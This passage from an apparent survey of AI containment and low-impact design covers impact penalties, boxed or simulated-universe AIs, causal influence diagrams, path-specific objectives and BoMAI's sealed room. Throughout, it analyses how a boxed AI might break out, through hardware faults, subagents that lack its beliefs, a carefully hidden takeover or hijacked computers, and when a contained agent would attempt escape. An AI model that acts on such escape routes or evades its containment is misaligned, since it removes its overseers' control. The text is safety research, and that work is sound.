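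The post describes an AI that avoids the outside, although the fixed volume and the deadline make its goal look local. The AI can only follow the other-universe rule by comparing the outside as it is with the outside as it would have been, and an AI with a local goal would have no use for that comparison.

One commenter objected that physics doesn't let an object affect only some things and not others, since everything with mass pulls on everything else. The rule therefore amounts to telling the AI not to exist. The commenter also pointed out that a nuclear explosion might count as "emitting waste heat and radiation". The author replied that the rule about releasing heat evenly was meant to prevent explosions, and added new rules. Any energy that escapes, including vibration, must affect people as little as possible. Energy coming in should carry as little information as possible, and the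 AI must communicate only through the book. The author admitted that the AI can't cut itself off from the universe, but thought "it shouldn't enjoy this fact".

An AI that can't have zero effect could still prefer small effects to large ones. Its designers would then have to define the size of an effect.

### Low-impact AI

Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, tried to do this for an AI with a simple or even dangerous goal, such as making paperclips. Their utility function is

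U = *u* − *μR*.

Here *u* rewards the task and *R* penalises impact. Because *u* has a maximum that the AI can easily get close to, even an enormous number of extra paperclips cannot outweigh a large penalty.

They measure impact against a world in which the AI was never turned on. The signal that turns it on travels through an unstable gas. The designers make it almost certain that the signal will arrive (*X*), but there is a tiny chance that the gas will block it (¬*X*). Because ¬*X* could really have happened, the AI can estimate what would probably have followed from it.

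No two such worlds would match atom for atom, so Armstrong and Levinstein compare them by a list of millions or billions of varied facts. Their examples include the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. If *V* is a complete set of values for the list, one version of the penalty is

*R* = max over *V* of |P(*V* | *X*) − P(*V* | ¬*X*)|.

Suppose the only fact on the list is whether a share index closes above some level next year, and the chance that it does is 50% if the AI stays off. A modest plan that earns *u* = 0.9 and raises the chance to 50.1% has *R* = 0.001. A plan that earns *u* = 1 by taking over the economy, and makes it certain that the index closes above that level, has *R* = 0.5. With *μ* = 10, the totals are 0.89 and −4, so the AI prefers the modest plan.

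Effects that nobody could have predicted don't count. In one of the paper's examples, an AI makes breakfast for a capricious voter, who votes differently because of the apricots in it and swings a very close election. The election result is a large change, but beforehand, the breakfast made neither result more likely.

The formula has a weakness that doesn't appear when there is only one variable. With billions of facts on the list, any complete set of values is extremely improbable whether the AI is on or off. The largest difference for any one set can therefore stay tiny even after a catastrophe, as long as the details of the catastrophe are hard to predict. Adding up the differences over all the sets would detect such a catastrophe, and Armstrong and Levinstein mention that "softer" versions of the formula might work.

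### A box that hides the AI

Armstrong and Levinstein also put their AI in a box, for the unusual purpose of hiding it from people. If people could see that the AI was running, they would report it, argue about it and perhaps change their plans for AI research. The worlds with *X* and ¬*X* would then differ a great deal even if the AI did nothing. When the AI is hidden, only its decisions can make the worlds differ, and the penalty is supposed to restrain those decisions.

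Containment requires that none of the AI's actions affect the outside. A hiding box only has to make the outside about as likely to turn out any given way when the AI is on and idle as when it is off, so it can work even if the AI's actions could affect the outside.

Armstrong's earlier post *Domesticating reduced impact AIs* illustrates the difference. It describes a box surrounded by a chaotic cloud of antimatter gas, with a bomb set to destroy everything inside after an hour. The gas is meant to erase small traces of what happened in the box. Armstrong tells readers to assume that the AI could easily get out and spread across the universe, and he gives it tools it could use to do so. The design works only if the AI doesn't want to use them that way.

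### Useful work and unwanted tidiness

Developers could try to get useful work from a low-impact AI by starting with a very large penalty weight, *μ*, so that the AI does nothing, and lowering it until the AI acts. Armstrong and Levinstein doubt that this is safe, because a single reduction might take the AI from doing nothing to doing something dangerous, with no useful stage in between. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) replaces the fixed penalty weight with one that the system adjusts as it runs, and gives formal guarantees about how often violations occur. These guarantees are more useful when violations are small and frequent than when a single violation would be a disaster.

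The developers could also exempt the AI's message from the penalty, which would then discourage every other route of influence. Armstrong and Levinstein warn that the message itself could still be very dangerous. In a stricter arrangement, the AI recommends one stock from a list of 1,000, or a random device picks one if the AI is off. The developers later announce whether that stock beat all the others. A random pick has a 1 in 1,000 chance of doing so. The penalty compares only worlds in which the developers announce success, so the AI can make success more likely, but the result should look like a world in which somebody made a lucky pick.

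Penalising change can also give an AI new reasons to interfere. *low impact*, an encyclopedia-style article on these agents, describes an AI that cures cancer under such a penalty and then keeps the annual death statistics constant by other means. The AI might edit its programmers so that they behave as they would have if it had done nothing, or spread across galaxies to keep everything else on its expected course. An AI that ignored the outside would have no reason to do any of this.

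The strength of these reasons depends on the baseline. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) compares three. The first is the starting state. With this baseline, the penalty includes changes the agent didn't cause, so the agent may have a reason to prevent them. The second is the state the world would now be in if the agent had never acted. The third, which the paper recommends, compares each action with doing nothing at that step. This avoids penalizing the agent repeatedly for one effect, but it also removes the reward for undoing earlier effects, which is a drawback when those effects are harmful.

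*The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) reports an experiment with language-model agents that gives some idea of how much a penalty reduces helpfulness. The agents could grant one another favours, some of which were traps that could harm an absent team. A penalty for harming that team cut the rate of harm among the trap favours from 43.9% to 24.1%. The share of favours the agents granted also fell, from 77.5% to 70.5%, so part of the improvement came from helping less. The penalty covered one specific harm, which is much easier to define than impact in general.

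### A universe with nothing outside it

*The Friendly AI Game* includes a proposal to put an AI inside a very simple simulated universe, such as the Game of Life. The Game of Life is a grid of cells that are each on or off, and a fixed rule determines each cell's next state from its current state and those of its eight neighbours. The AI's goal is to spell out the answer to a formal question at a chosen spot in the grid. Under its prior, the probabilities it holds before seeing any evidence, this universe is the only one. The developers run the simulation for many cycles, stop it, and read the answer.

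The AI's goal is already local, and its prior adds a second safeguard. An AI that assigns zero probability to the existence of processors or programmers can't plan to get more processors by deceiving programmers.

A critic answered that the AI might break out anyway. If some pattern of cells happened to trigger a fault in the real computer that helped the AI, the AI would mistake the effect for a strange hidden property of the Game of Life and use it, much as people use quantum mechanics without thinking that they have left the universe. The AI would then be acting on the real world while believing that it doesn't exist.

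The proposer replied that the critic had the wrong prior in mind. The intended prior was "this mathematical structure is all that exists", which gives strange properties zero probability. "The universe I observe is all that exists" allows them, and the proposer didn't know how to write it as a prior. The AI could begin with complete knowledge of the initial state, in a grid that was empty apart from its own machinery. That answers the objection as long as the computer always follows the rules.

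Another player imagined a cosmic ray flipping a cell. The AI would see its laws of physics fail. It might combine this with clues in its own goal, such as why anyone would want this particular answer, and work out that it was in a simulation. Giving the outside a prior probability of exactly zero doesn't reliably prevent this. Under Bayes' theorem, no evidence can raise that probability, but if the AI's only hypothesis also rules out the flipped cell, updating on it means dividing zero by zero. The AI's next beliefs are then undefined, and they depend on whatever the programmers wrote for that case, perhaps without meaning to.

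A defender suggested computing every cell twice, or as many times as necessary, and halting if the results disagreed. Suppose one copy gets a cell wrong once in 10¹⁸ updates and a run has 10¹⁵ updates. With one copy, the chance of an error somewhere in the run is about 1 in 1,000. With two independent copies, an error goes undetected only if both make the same mistake at once, which has a chance of about 1 in 10²¹. This protects well against cosmic rays but not against a bug in the simulator, which would give the same wrong result in every copy.

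The objection about subagents applies even if the hardware works correctly. To solve its problem, the AI might create other AIs that don't share its prior. These AIs could conclude that their maker is probably wrong about the world, and use this knowledge to overthrow it and pursue their own goals. To prevent this, a designer would have to ensure that everything the AI builds shares its false belief, including systems it builds because they learn better than it does.

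Others in the thread doubted that the design was worth the trouble. They argued that the AI couldn't translate a book or advise anyone on making money without information about the real world, and that a simple theorem prover might be enough for mathematics. The proposer answered that a simulated universe gives a precise meaning to "actions" and "utility functions", and lets the AI improve itself.

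### Keeping an AI ignorant

The more an AI has to know about the real world, the harder it is to keep it ignorant of one particular thing. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Epistemic exclusion*, asks how anyone could build an AI that predicts everything well except what is in your basement. Most facts are linked to many others, so an AI trying to predict the rest of the house accurately might construct something that was technically not a model of the basement but served the same purpose. Yudkowsky adds that partial ignorance may be good enough for many practical purposes. *For Limited Superintelligences, Epistemic Exclusion is Harder than Robustness to Logical Exploitation* argues that such ignorance is likely to be unstable, because an AI may have to undo it to do its job.

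Good evidence for the false world would help keep an agent from believing in the outside. *AI in a vat* (2025) points out that an agent interacts with its world only through its inputs and outputs, so a simulation needs only the details that affect them. In principle, developers could compress the simulation a great deal, and no agent, however clever, could tell it from the full version. But this assumes that the simulator works perfectly, and the cosmic ray would give the agent an input that nobody designed.

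Some proposals instead rely on the AI believing that there may be a world outside its own. *A testable framework for AI alignment* (2026) describes Bostrom's idea of "anthropic capture", in which an AI with modest goals thinks it may well be in a simulation and behaves in ways it expects the simulators to reward. Such an AI would have an instrumental reason to care about simulators it can't see, and the safeguard would fail if it stopped believing in them.

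### If the barrier fails

Suppose a technician connects the AI's computer to the internet by mistake. An AI that ignores the outside will treat the connection as another resource and use it if the likely gain to its domain is worth the risk. It has no reason to tell anyone about the mistake.

A low-impact AI has a reason to leave the connection alone, since using it would probably change things outside. In *Domesticating reduced impact AIs*, Armstrong also expects the design to fail in a safe direction. If the AI predicts better than its designers expected, it will foresee more of its own effects, so the penalty will grow and the AI will have more reason to do nothing.

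Its critics worry more about a failure to hide the AI. If people found out that it had made a paperclip, they might act differently, and the penalty would be large. One commenter suggested that the AI might therefore take over the universe very carefully, so that nobody ever discovered the paperclip or the takeover. Armstrong replied that the AI calculates the penalty from its own predictions, and that it can distinguish a secretly conquered world from an untouched one as easily as an openly conquered one. The critic still expected a secret takeover to get a smaller penalty. Armstrong is right if the penalty compares exact worlds, because any two different worlds are then equally far apart. But by that measure a harmless world in which somebody notices the paperclip also gets the full penalty. His reply therefore depends on an assumption, stated in his answers to commenters, that nobody observes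 the AI and the paperclip almost certainly goes undetected.

*Epiphenomenal Oracles Ignore Holes in the Box* (SilentCal, 2018) describes a case where the barrier fails and the AI holds a different false belief. This oracle believes in the outside world but is certain that none of its actions can affect that world or its own internal state. It writes correct answers because it values having written them. Suppose that while trying to finish a long calculation, it accidentally creates a network of hijacked computers, which do the work and send back the result. The oracle can't conclude that it caused this. It will probably decide that another AI just like it physically exists in the outside world, and see no point in trying to hijack computers itself.

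The belief only removes the oracle's reason to exploit the hole on purpose, and the computers hijacked by accident stay hijacked. SilentCal thought the belief might be corrected if the oracle built a subagent that tried things at random and repeated whatever worked, since learning this way requires no theory of cause and effect. One commenter worried about what an AI with such inaccurate beliefs might do after escaping. SilentCal was less worried, because an escaped AI with accurate beliefs would be at least as bad.

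### If outsiders interfere

An AI that ignores the outside is indifferent to intruders until they affect its domain. If they trample the garden or unplug the computer, it has an instrumental incentive to stop them, and its goal does not limit how much force it uses.

A commenter on *AI that doesn't want to get out* expected people to try to break into the building that housed the first machine intelligence, using the resources of the whole outside world. The author answered that they would have only themselves to blame when the AI turned their remains into nanomachines. Killing the intruders is consistent with the rule against letting anything in, but is hard to reconcile with the rule about leaving the world as if the AI had been in another universe. It is also unclear what the second rule requires, because if the AI had been elsewhere, the intruders might have found an empty building and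 gone home, or might never have come.

For an AI that believes only in its simulation, interference is evidence that its beliefs are wrong. Armstrong uses this in *virtual models of virtual ais in virtual worlds*. His AI considers two hypotheses: H₁, that its model of the virtual world is entirely correct, and H₂, that random bits sometimes flip. It can press a button that ends the simulation. It earns *u*, between 0 and 1, if H₁ is true and 2 if H₂ is true, and its total is multiplied by *r*, slightly below 1, for every step before it presses the button. It gains nothing by waiting under H₂, so the more it suspects H₂, the more reason it has to press the button.

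Suppose *r* = 0.99 and one more step of work would raise *u* from 0.50 to 0.52. If the AI assigns probability *p* to H₂ and weights the two rewards accordingly, pressing now is worth 0.50(1 − *p*) + 2*p*, and waiting one step is worth 0.99 × [0.52(1 − *p*) + 2*p*]. Waiting is better as long as *p* is below about 0.43, so with these numbers the AI would keep working despite quite serious doubts. Armstrong says the exact formula could probably be improved. Still, an AI that treats interference as a reason to stop seems much safer than one whose response nobody has defined.

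In the same post, Armstrong describes an idea that didn't work. He had wanted an AI that knew about the real world but left that knowledge out of its calculations, and that wouldn't try to modify itself. He realised that the last condition would also require the AI to stop anyone else from modifying it. The AI would then have preferences about the real world, and might devote part of itself to manipulating the real world.

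### If the goal is slightly wrong

A local goal has to give the outside a weight of exactly zero. Even a small weight given by mistake can dominate, because the outside is much larger than the domain. If an AI could improve the garden by 100 points and the outside by a million, and it gave the outside a weight of 0.001, it would get 1,000 points from the outside and only 100 from the garden. It would then spend most of its effort on the outside, making changes that nobody else might consider improvements.

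The main attraction of a low-impact AI is that it can better tolerate mistakes in *u*. Armstrong and Levinstein want it to be safe even when it has been told to make paperclips with no mention of people. Mistakes in *R* are more serious. If the list of facts leaves out something important, the AI can change that thing without penalty, and the penalty on everything else steers it towards plans that do so. *Low impact* also describes how a penalty can fail when two AIs have the same task. Each can reason that the other would do the work if it did nothing, and so calculate that it has almost no impact. *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* studies a related problem in a grid world where a robot under an impact penalty can assemble a second robot with all the same abilities.

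Making an agent disbelieve in the outside world does not correct a bad goal, and small errors in that belief can grow. If the designers leave the agent with a one-in-a-billion probability that an outside world exists, three independent observations, each 1,000 times more likely if that world exists than if it doesn't, bring the odds to about even.

A mistaken goal can also do harm through the AI's answer, even if the AI never learns that anyone will read it. In *virtual models of virtual ais in virtual worlds*, Armstrong imagines asking an AI to cure the flu in a detailed model of human biology. The AI designs a virus that makes people almost immune. The developers test the virus successfully and release it. A few years later it kills everyone, which ends the flu. Armstrong suggests defining death inside the model, so that the developers can check whether the AI's cure depends on people dying.

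## Causal diagrams: which routes each property closes

The garden AI would gain nothing by attacking the towns if it couldn't act on them, or if nothing from them could help the garden. A causal influence diagram draws these links as arrows, so people can check which ones a safety measure removes.

### Four nodes and five arrows

The diagram has a node for each thing that can vary, and an arrow from one node to another means that the first directly affects the second. Four nodes are enough to compare local goals with barriers: the agent's *decision*, *outside* (the state of the world outside the domain), *inside* (the state of the domain) and the agent's *utility*.

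For an agent with no local goal and no barrier around it, the diagram has five arrows:

- decision → inside, because the agent acts in its domain
- decision → outside, because it can also act elsewhere
- outside → inside, because the rest of the world affects the domain
- inside → utility, because the agent cares about the domain
- outside → utility, because it also cares about the rest of the world for its own sake

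A local goal removes outside → utility. Containment removes decision → outside, and isolation removes outside → inside.

The arrows in a causal influence diagram can't form a loop, so this one can't also have an arrow from inside to outside. But events inside a domain often affect the rest of the world. For example, a gardener who sells vegetables changes what the neighbours eat. A more detailed diagram would show this with separate nodes for each moment, so that the garden today could affect the towns tomorrow. Containment has to block these indirect routes as well.

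### A stake and the means to act on it

A chess program would benefit if its opponent resigned at once, but it may have no way to make that happen. Under the definition in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019), the program would always have an incentive to influence the resignation. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) uses this example to criticise that definition. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021), by members of both teams, has separate terms for what an agent would like to control and what it can use its decision to control.

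The agent has positive value of control over a node *X* if it could do better by setting *X* as well as making its own decision:

max over π of E(U | π) < max over π and *g* of E(U | π, *g*).

Here π is a policy, a rule that turns what the agent observes into a decision, and *g* is a new rule for *X* that uses only the things *X* already depends on. Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram with one decision allows positive value of control over *X* if and only if it has a directed path, a chain of arrows that all point forwards, from *X* to utility. The path must remain after removing the arrows from any observations that can't help the agent decide. The four-node diagram has no observations, so there is nothing to remove.

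This is nearly the same as having a stake in *X*, and both need a path from *X* to utility. The difference is that value of control counts only changes for the better. If forests already covered as much of the Earth as they could, the forest agent would have no value of control over them, but it would still have a stake in them, because a fire would lower its utility.

An instrumental control incentive requires the means as well. Suppose the agent chooses action *a*. Let *X*(*a′*) be the value *X* would have had if the agent had chosen *a′* instead, and let *U*[*a*; *X*(*a′*)] be the utility if *X* took that value while everything else followed from *a*. The agent has an instrumental control incentive on *X* if, under every optimal policy,

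E(*U*[*a*; *X*(*a′*)]) ≠ E(*U*[*a*])

for some alternative *a′*, given what the agent has observed. In other words, the agent's influence on *X* makes a difference to its utility, apart from everything else its action does. A diagram with one decision allows such an incentive on *X* if and only if it has a directed path decision → *X* → utility, which may pass through other nodes on the way.

Everitt and colleagues illustrate the difference with a system that picks posts for a user and tries to maximize clicks. The user's opinions before and after seeing the posts both affect the clicks. The system could benefit from controlling either, so the diagram allows positive value of control over both. But the posts can't change what the user thought beforehand, so the system can have an instrumental control incentive only on the later opinions.

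### Possible incentives and actual ones

The proofs cover both directions of "if and only if". Soundness means that a missing path rules out the incentive, whatever the probabilities and utilities. For the instrumental control incentive, this holds because *U*[*a*; *X*(*a′*)] equals *U*[*a*] when either part of the path is missing. If no path leads from the decision to *X*, then *X*(*a′*) is the same for every *a′*. If no path leads from *X* to utility, then changing *X* doesn't change utility.

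Completeness means that if the path exists, some choice of probabilities and pay-offs produces the incentive. One such choice makes every node on the path copy the one before it. A rule based only on the arrows therefore couldn't rule out any more incentives than this one.

So a missing path guarantees that the agent has no incentive, while a path that is present shows only that an incentive is possible. For example, an agent might be able to bring extra light into a garden without making the garden any more beautiful. The path would exist, but the agent would have no incentive to use it.

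Everitt and colleagues list further limits. The diagram doesn't measure how strong an incentive is, and people need to know what affects what to draw it. Diagrams are also poorly suited to causal relationships that change over time, which is a problem when a technician might connect a sealed computer to a network. The analysis covers only one decision, but that decision can be the choice of a whole policy, which makes the restriction less serious.

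Everitt, Fox and colleagues write in *Incentives from a causal perspective* that studying incentives can help people predict behaviour without fully understanding a system's internal workings, although some incentives can only be inferred from a causal model. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) calls the analysis descriptive because it derives incentives from a given causal graph. The same paper points out that an incentive, however people describe it, affects behaviour only if it enters the agent's decision problem. Engineers who leave an arrow out of a diagram still have to build a system without the corresponding causal link.

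### What remains after each arrow goes

The table below shows whether each of the two criteria holds for each combination of the three properties. Its last column shows whether the agent's actions can affect the outside at all.

| Design | Path from outside to utility | Path from decision through outside to utility | Actions can affect the outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| None of the three | Yes | Yes | Yes |
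| Local goal | Yes, through inside | Yes, through inside | Yes |
| Isolation | Yes, directly | Yes, directly | Yes |
| Containment | Yes | No | No |
| Local goal and containment | Yes, through inside | No | No |
| Isolation and containment | Yes, directly | No | No |
| Local goal and isolation | No | No | Yes |
| All three | No | No | No |

A local goal alone leaves open the route decision → outside → inside → utility, which is the route the factory reply describes. Designers can remove the incentive to influence the outside either by containing the agent or by giving it a local goal and isolating its domain.

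A contained agent without the other two properties still has a stake in the outside, so a single new connection can restore the incentive. An agent with a local goal in an isolated domain has no such stake, but its actions can still affect the outside. Armstrong's abstract room, with its fixed model, takes this second approach, at least within a single run.

A garden is very hard to isolate because it needs rain. For a goal that is local in time, the order of events provides part of the isolation. If the domain is the current step and the outside is everything that happens later, no arrow can run from outside to inside, because later events don't affect earlier ones. A local goal is then enough to remove the incentive.

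*MONA* (2025) proves a result of this kind for reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards. When an ordinary agent acts, it has a control incentive on every state and reward from that step onwards, because each state affects the next. An agent trained with the paper's method maximises only the current step's reward, part of which comes from approval of its action. It has a control incentive on the current state and its rewards but not on later ones, even though its action still affects later states. Events elsewhere during the current step may still help or hinder it, which is one reason to put a myopic agent in a box.

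### The greenhouse

Suppose an agent runs a greenhouse beside a town, and its utility is the size of the harvest. It has three plans, with invented numbers:

- It tends the plants and gets a harvest of 100.
- It tends the plants and diverts the town's electricity to extra lamps, for a harvest of 130. The town goes dark.
- It tends the plants and runs a heater on fuel stored in the greenhouse, for a harvest of 105. The heater vents its fumes into the street, where they make the neighbours ill.

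The agent's goal is local in every case, so its choice depends on the barrier.

| Barrier | Tend | Divert | Vent | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 130 | 105 | Divert |
| Isolation | 100 | 100 | 105 | Vent |
| Containment | 100 | Not possible | Not possible | Tend |

Isolation stops the town's electricity from reaching the plants. The agent could still cut off the town, but this would no longer improve the harvest. Isolation doesn't stop the fumes from leaving, so venting them becomes the agent's best plan. Containment stops the agent from taking the electricity and from releasing the fumes.

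The definition of an instrumental control incentive separates the two kinds of harm. With no barrier, the agent diverts the electricity and gets 130. If the outside stayed as it would have been under tending, the town would keep its electricity, the lamps would have no power, and the harvest would be only 100. Because of this difference, the agent has an instrumental control incentive on the outside. With isolation, the agent vents the fumes and gets 105. It would still get 105 if the air in the street stayed clean while everything else in the plan went ahead, so it gains nothing from the state of the street.

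The neighbours' illness is by-product harm, which an agent can cause for even a very small gain inside. Here the agent makes people ill for 5 extra units, and it would do the same for 0.1. Designers could make tending the best plan again by subtracting more than 5 points for the illness, but they would have to think of the fumes beforehand.

### Harm as a means and harm as a side effect

In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) use intention to make a similar distinction. In one example, Bob sets fire to his garage to collect the insurance money, and the fire destroys Alice's car, as he knew it would. Bob intended to collect the money, because he would no longer want to start the fire if he were going to get the money anyway. But he would still start it if the car were going to burn anyway, so he didn't intend to destroy the car. The paper proves that intention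 has the same graphical criterion as an instrumental control incentive.

This definition matches what lawyers call direct intent. A broader notion, indirect intent, also includes the almost certain side effects of what someone intends. By that standard, Bob intended to destroy the car, and a greenhouse agent that knew about the fumes intended to make its neighbours ill.

The neighbours are equally ill whichever definition applies, but the distinction helps predict how the agent will respond if they try to protect themselves. If they fit a filter over the vent and the harvest stays at 105, the agent has no reason to remove it. But if the town puts a lock on its power supply, an agent that wants the electricity has a reason to look for another way in. Outsiders may find by-product harm easier to stop than deliberate harm, because the agent doesn't need it to happen.

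Observers who don't know a system's goal can use a version of the test. They make an outcome certain and see whether the system changes its behaviour. Ward and colleagues tried this with OpenAI's GPT-4. A user who feared a heart attack asked whether to chew some aspirin, and the model told them to call for emergency help and not to treat themselves. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, the model recommended the aspirin. By this test, it had intended to get an ambulance to the user.

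The same test gave a strange result in another case, where GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. GPT-4 more likely refused because the added sentence drew attention to the explosive than because the model had intended to teach the user, although the test taken at face value indicates the latter. The test is reliable only if it makes one outcome certain without changing anything else that affects the system's behaviour, which is difficult when the change is a sentence in a conversation.

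Intention also depends on what the agent believes. In another example from the paper, Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him, loses control of the car, and runs over a pedestrian who turns out to be his uncle. He didn't intend this, because he didn't know who the pedestrian was. A diagram can show either how the world works or how the agent thinks it works. SilentCal's oracle is certain that it can't affect the outside, so its own world-model has no arrow from decision to outside, but a diagram of the real world does. The oracle's beliefs explain what it tries to do, but people need the real-world diagram to find out what it might damage.

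### Paying for an escape

The containment in the greenhouse example is perfect. Suppose instead that a contained agent can spend 10 units of its harvest on an escape attempt that succeeds with probability *p*. It gets 100 units if it stays and tends the plants. If escaping would gain it another *G* units, an attempt has an expected value of 100 − 10 + *pG*, so the agent tries to escape when *p* is greater than 10/*G*.

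An agent that values crops wherever they grow could add 1,000 units outside if it got out, so it tries to escape when *p* exceeds 1%. The agent with the local goal would gain only the 30 extra units from diverting the town's electricity, so it tries when *p* exceeds 1/3. If the greenhouse is also isolated, and stays isolated after an escape, this agent would gain only the 5 units from venting. It never tries, because *p* would have to exceed 2, which is impossible for a probability.

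These thresholds are only illustrative. If an attempt lost the agent 1 unit instead of 10, they would fall to 0.1%, about 3% and 20%, and even the isolated agent would sometimes try. Their order would also change if the greenhouse were so short of electricity that escaping would add 5,000 units to its harvest. The local agent would then try at a lower chance of success than the agent that values crops everywhere. A local goal makes escape less attractive only if the domain has little to gain from the outside.

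Isolation may also fail when containment does. A network cable carries data both ways, and a person who unlocks a door to let something out may let something else in. If an escape let the town's electricity into the greenhouse, the agent's gain would return to 30 and its threshold to 1/3.

The isolated agent's 5 units are consistent with the table of designs, which shows no path from the outside to its utility. The four-node diagram leaves out the barrier, which keeps the fumes in and so prevents the agent from running the heater. Removing the barrier would therefore improve the harvest. A diagram with a node for the barrier would have the path decision → barrier → inside → utility.

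The choice of nodes can also hide a route through the outside. A commenter on *counterfactual control incentives* (Armstrong and Gorman, 2021) points out that a single arrow can always replace a chain that passes through a node, without changing the model's predictions. For example, a diagram might show decision → inside as one arrow when the agent works by persuading a technician to adjust the thermostat. The arrow would be correct, but nobody could use the diagram to check whether the agent had an incentive to influence the technician.

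### Closing a route in the objective

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) changes what the agent maximises instead of building a barrier. The agent gets no credit for effects that run through certain variables, so it has no reason to use those variables.

The method was developed for "delicate" variables, which are hard to define a good reward for and easy to harm on purpose. A person's political beliefs are an example. It would be difficult, and perhaps unethical, to write down which beliefs a system should encourage. Designers can avoid the problem by removing any reason for the system to influence beliefs.

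Let *Z* be the delicate part of the world, and let *ā* be a default action. The agent scores each possible action *a* by

*U*[*a*; *Z*(*ā*)].

This is the utility that would result if the agent took action *a* while *Z* turned out as it would have under the default action. The calculation also assumes a policy for the agent's later actions. The formal path-specific effect subtracts the utility under the default action, but that utility is the same for every *a*, so it doesn't affect the choice. The definition of an instrumental control incentive similarly gives one variable the value it would have had under a different action.

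In the greenhouse, let *Z* be the whole outside and let tending be the default. Tending scores 100. Diverting also scores 100, because its score is calculated as if the electricity stayed in the town. Venting scores 105, so the agent vents, as it did in the isolated greenhouse.

The objective also closes the direct route from the outside to utility. An agent that valued crops everywhere would count those outside the greenhouse at their default amount, whichever plan it chose. Treating the whole outside as delicate can therefore remove the incentive even if the original goal isn't local.

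Farquhar and colleagues describe an agent rewarded for reaching an ice cream before it melts. The long way gives a reward of 1, and a short path gives 10, but a person is standing on the short path. The agent can push the person into a river, which gives no reward of its own, and then take the short path. A standard agent pushes the person and gets 10. With a path-specific objective that treats the person's position as delicate, the agent calculates as though the person will stay on the path whatever it does. The short path then appears useless, so the agent goes the long way.

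If the person falls into the river for some other reason, this agent takes the short path. The researchers also tested an agent that chose a random action 10% of the time, which sometimes pushed the person by accident and then took the short path. The researchers see this flexibility as an advantage, since the agent adapts to changes in the delicate variable without causing them on purpose. It also means the agent has no reason to help the person out of the water.

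An agent with a path-specific objective gains nothing by moving the delicate variable in either direction, whereas a low-impact AI's penalty can give it a reason to prevent or reverse changes.

### Side effects and missing arrows

A comment on *counterfactual control incentives* gives an example with posts about cats and pandas. An agent picks five posts, each linking to the next, to maximize the number of links the user follows. The user follows a link to a cat post with probability 50% and a link to a first panda post with probability 40%. Reading a panda post makes the user so interested in pandas that they are certain to follow every later panda link.

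With five links of each kind, the cats would get about 0.97 clicks on average and the pandas 2. An agent that ignored the change in the user's interests would calculate only about 0.66 clicks for the pandas and choose the cats. The same commenter describes a site where every available post changes the user's opinions, so removing the agent's incentive to change them wouldn't prevent it from doing so.

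Farquhar and colleagues found this kind of side effect in an experiment where neural networks recommended articles on 10 topics to 10 types of simulated user. Users who clicked on an article became more likely to return, and all users became more interested in the topics they saw. The researchers treated the users' preferences as delicate, but not their loyalty, because a system may reasonably earn loyalty by giving good service. In runs with 100 random seeds, path-specific objectives slowed the drift in preferences but didn't stop it, with little loss of accuracy. Even random recommendations caused some drift, because users came to like what they saw.

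The method is therefore safe only if the delicate variable is also stable, meaning that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to harm it. The paper compares such a variable to a puzzle box, which opens easily when pressed in the right places but survives clumsy handling. The neighbours' health in the greenhouse example isn't stable, because the agent damages it while trying to do something else. Finding one ordinary action that causes harm proves that a system is unstable, but according to the paper, stability is hard to prove.

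Armstrong and Gorman raise a more serious worry about recommender systems whose objectives use people's original opinions in place of the influenced ones. If a delicate variable is closely linked to something the agent still tries to improve, the agent may behave as though it were manipulating that variable. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a user who finds radicalising content the most interesting, so that a system aiming only to interest them would also radicalise them. Replying to Armstrong and Gorman, the researchers who had developed the theory agreed that an agent can influence a variable without having a control incentive on it. They had already added "instrumental" to the term to distinguish such incentives from control as a side effect. Armstrong still thought the problem was more dangerous than the reply suggested. The criterion remains correct about what the agent uses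 as a means, but a side effect that occurs every time could harm users just as much.

The calculation also has practical problems. It combines two histories that can't both happen, because the agent takes action *a* in one and the default action in the other. Farquhar and colleagues point out that experiments alone can't identify the result, except for effects within a single time step. A simulator can calculate the result with additional assumptions. Otherwise, designers have to estimate how the delicate variable would develop if the agent took the default action. They can simulate a trusted policy, use a rule for how the variable normally changes, or hold it at its current value. The estimate must not depend on the action the agent is considering, or the incentive will return.

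Designers also have to observe the delicate variable and include it in a correct causal diagram. Suppose the greenhouse's designers treat the town's electricity as delicate but forget that a pipe connects the greenhouse to the town's reservoir. The agent has no reason to take the electricity, but it can still drain the reservoir to improve its harvest.

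## A proof that uses both: Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence

In *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019) describe Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence (BoMAI), a myopic agent that works in a sealed room with one door. They prove that, under certain assumptions, the agent will eventually see no advantage in gaining power outside the room. Such a room has fewer routes that its designers may forget to include in a causal diagram than a greenhouse with pipes and vents.

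The design responds to a problem with AIXI, Hutter's earlier theoretical agent. An agent that maximises reward over its whole future could get more reward by seizing control of its source than by doing its tasks. To keep that control, it might have to stop people from interfering. BoMAI learns and plans much as AIXI does, but its goal is local in time, and the room delays the agent's effects on the world.

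### The room and the objective

BoMAI runs on a computer in a room with a human operator. The computer has no connection to the outside. At each step, BoMAI prints text on a screen, and the operator enters a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. An episode has *m* steps.

The door stays locked during the episode. If the operator presses the button to open it, the episode ends before the door opens, and BoMAI gets a reward of 0 for every remaining step. The next episode begins only when an operator starts it, which locks the door again.

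The operator is there to give rewards, not to act as a guard. Software could do this for simple tasks, but nobody knows how to write a program that judges whether a research proposal is promising.

An appendix to the paper describes a possible design for the room. The operator sits in a glass box inside two concrete boxes, with a near-vacuum in each gap and a metal cage around the outside to block radio signals. The computer is in the inner concrete wall, where the operator can see the screen but can't reach the hardware. The operator types by blocking laser beams. If the pressure rises in either gap, the system erases the computer's memory and blows up the installation. Cohen and colleagues also consider whether someone could signal by blocking neutrinos, but a person blocks only about one every few years. They think a nation or a large company could afford the room.

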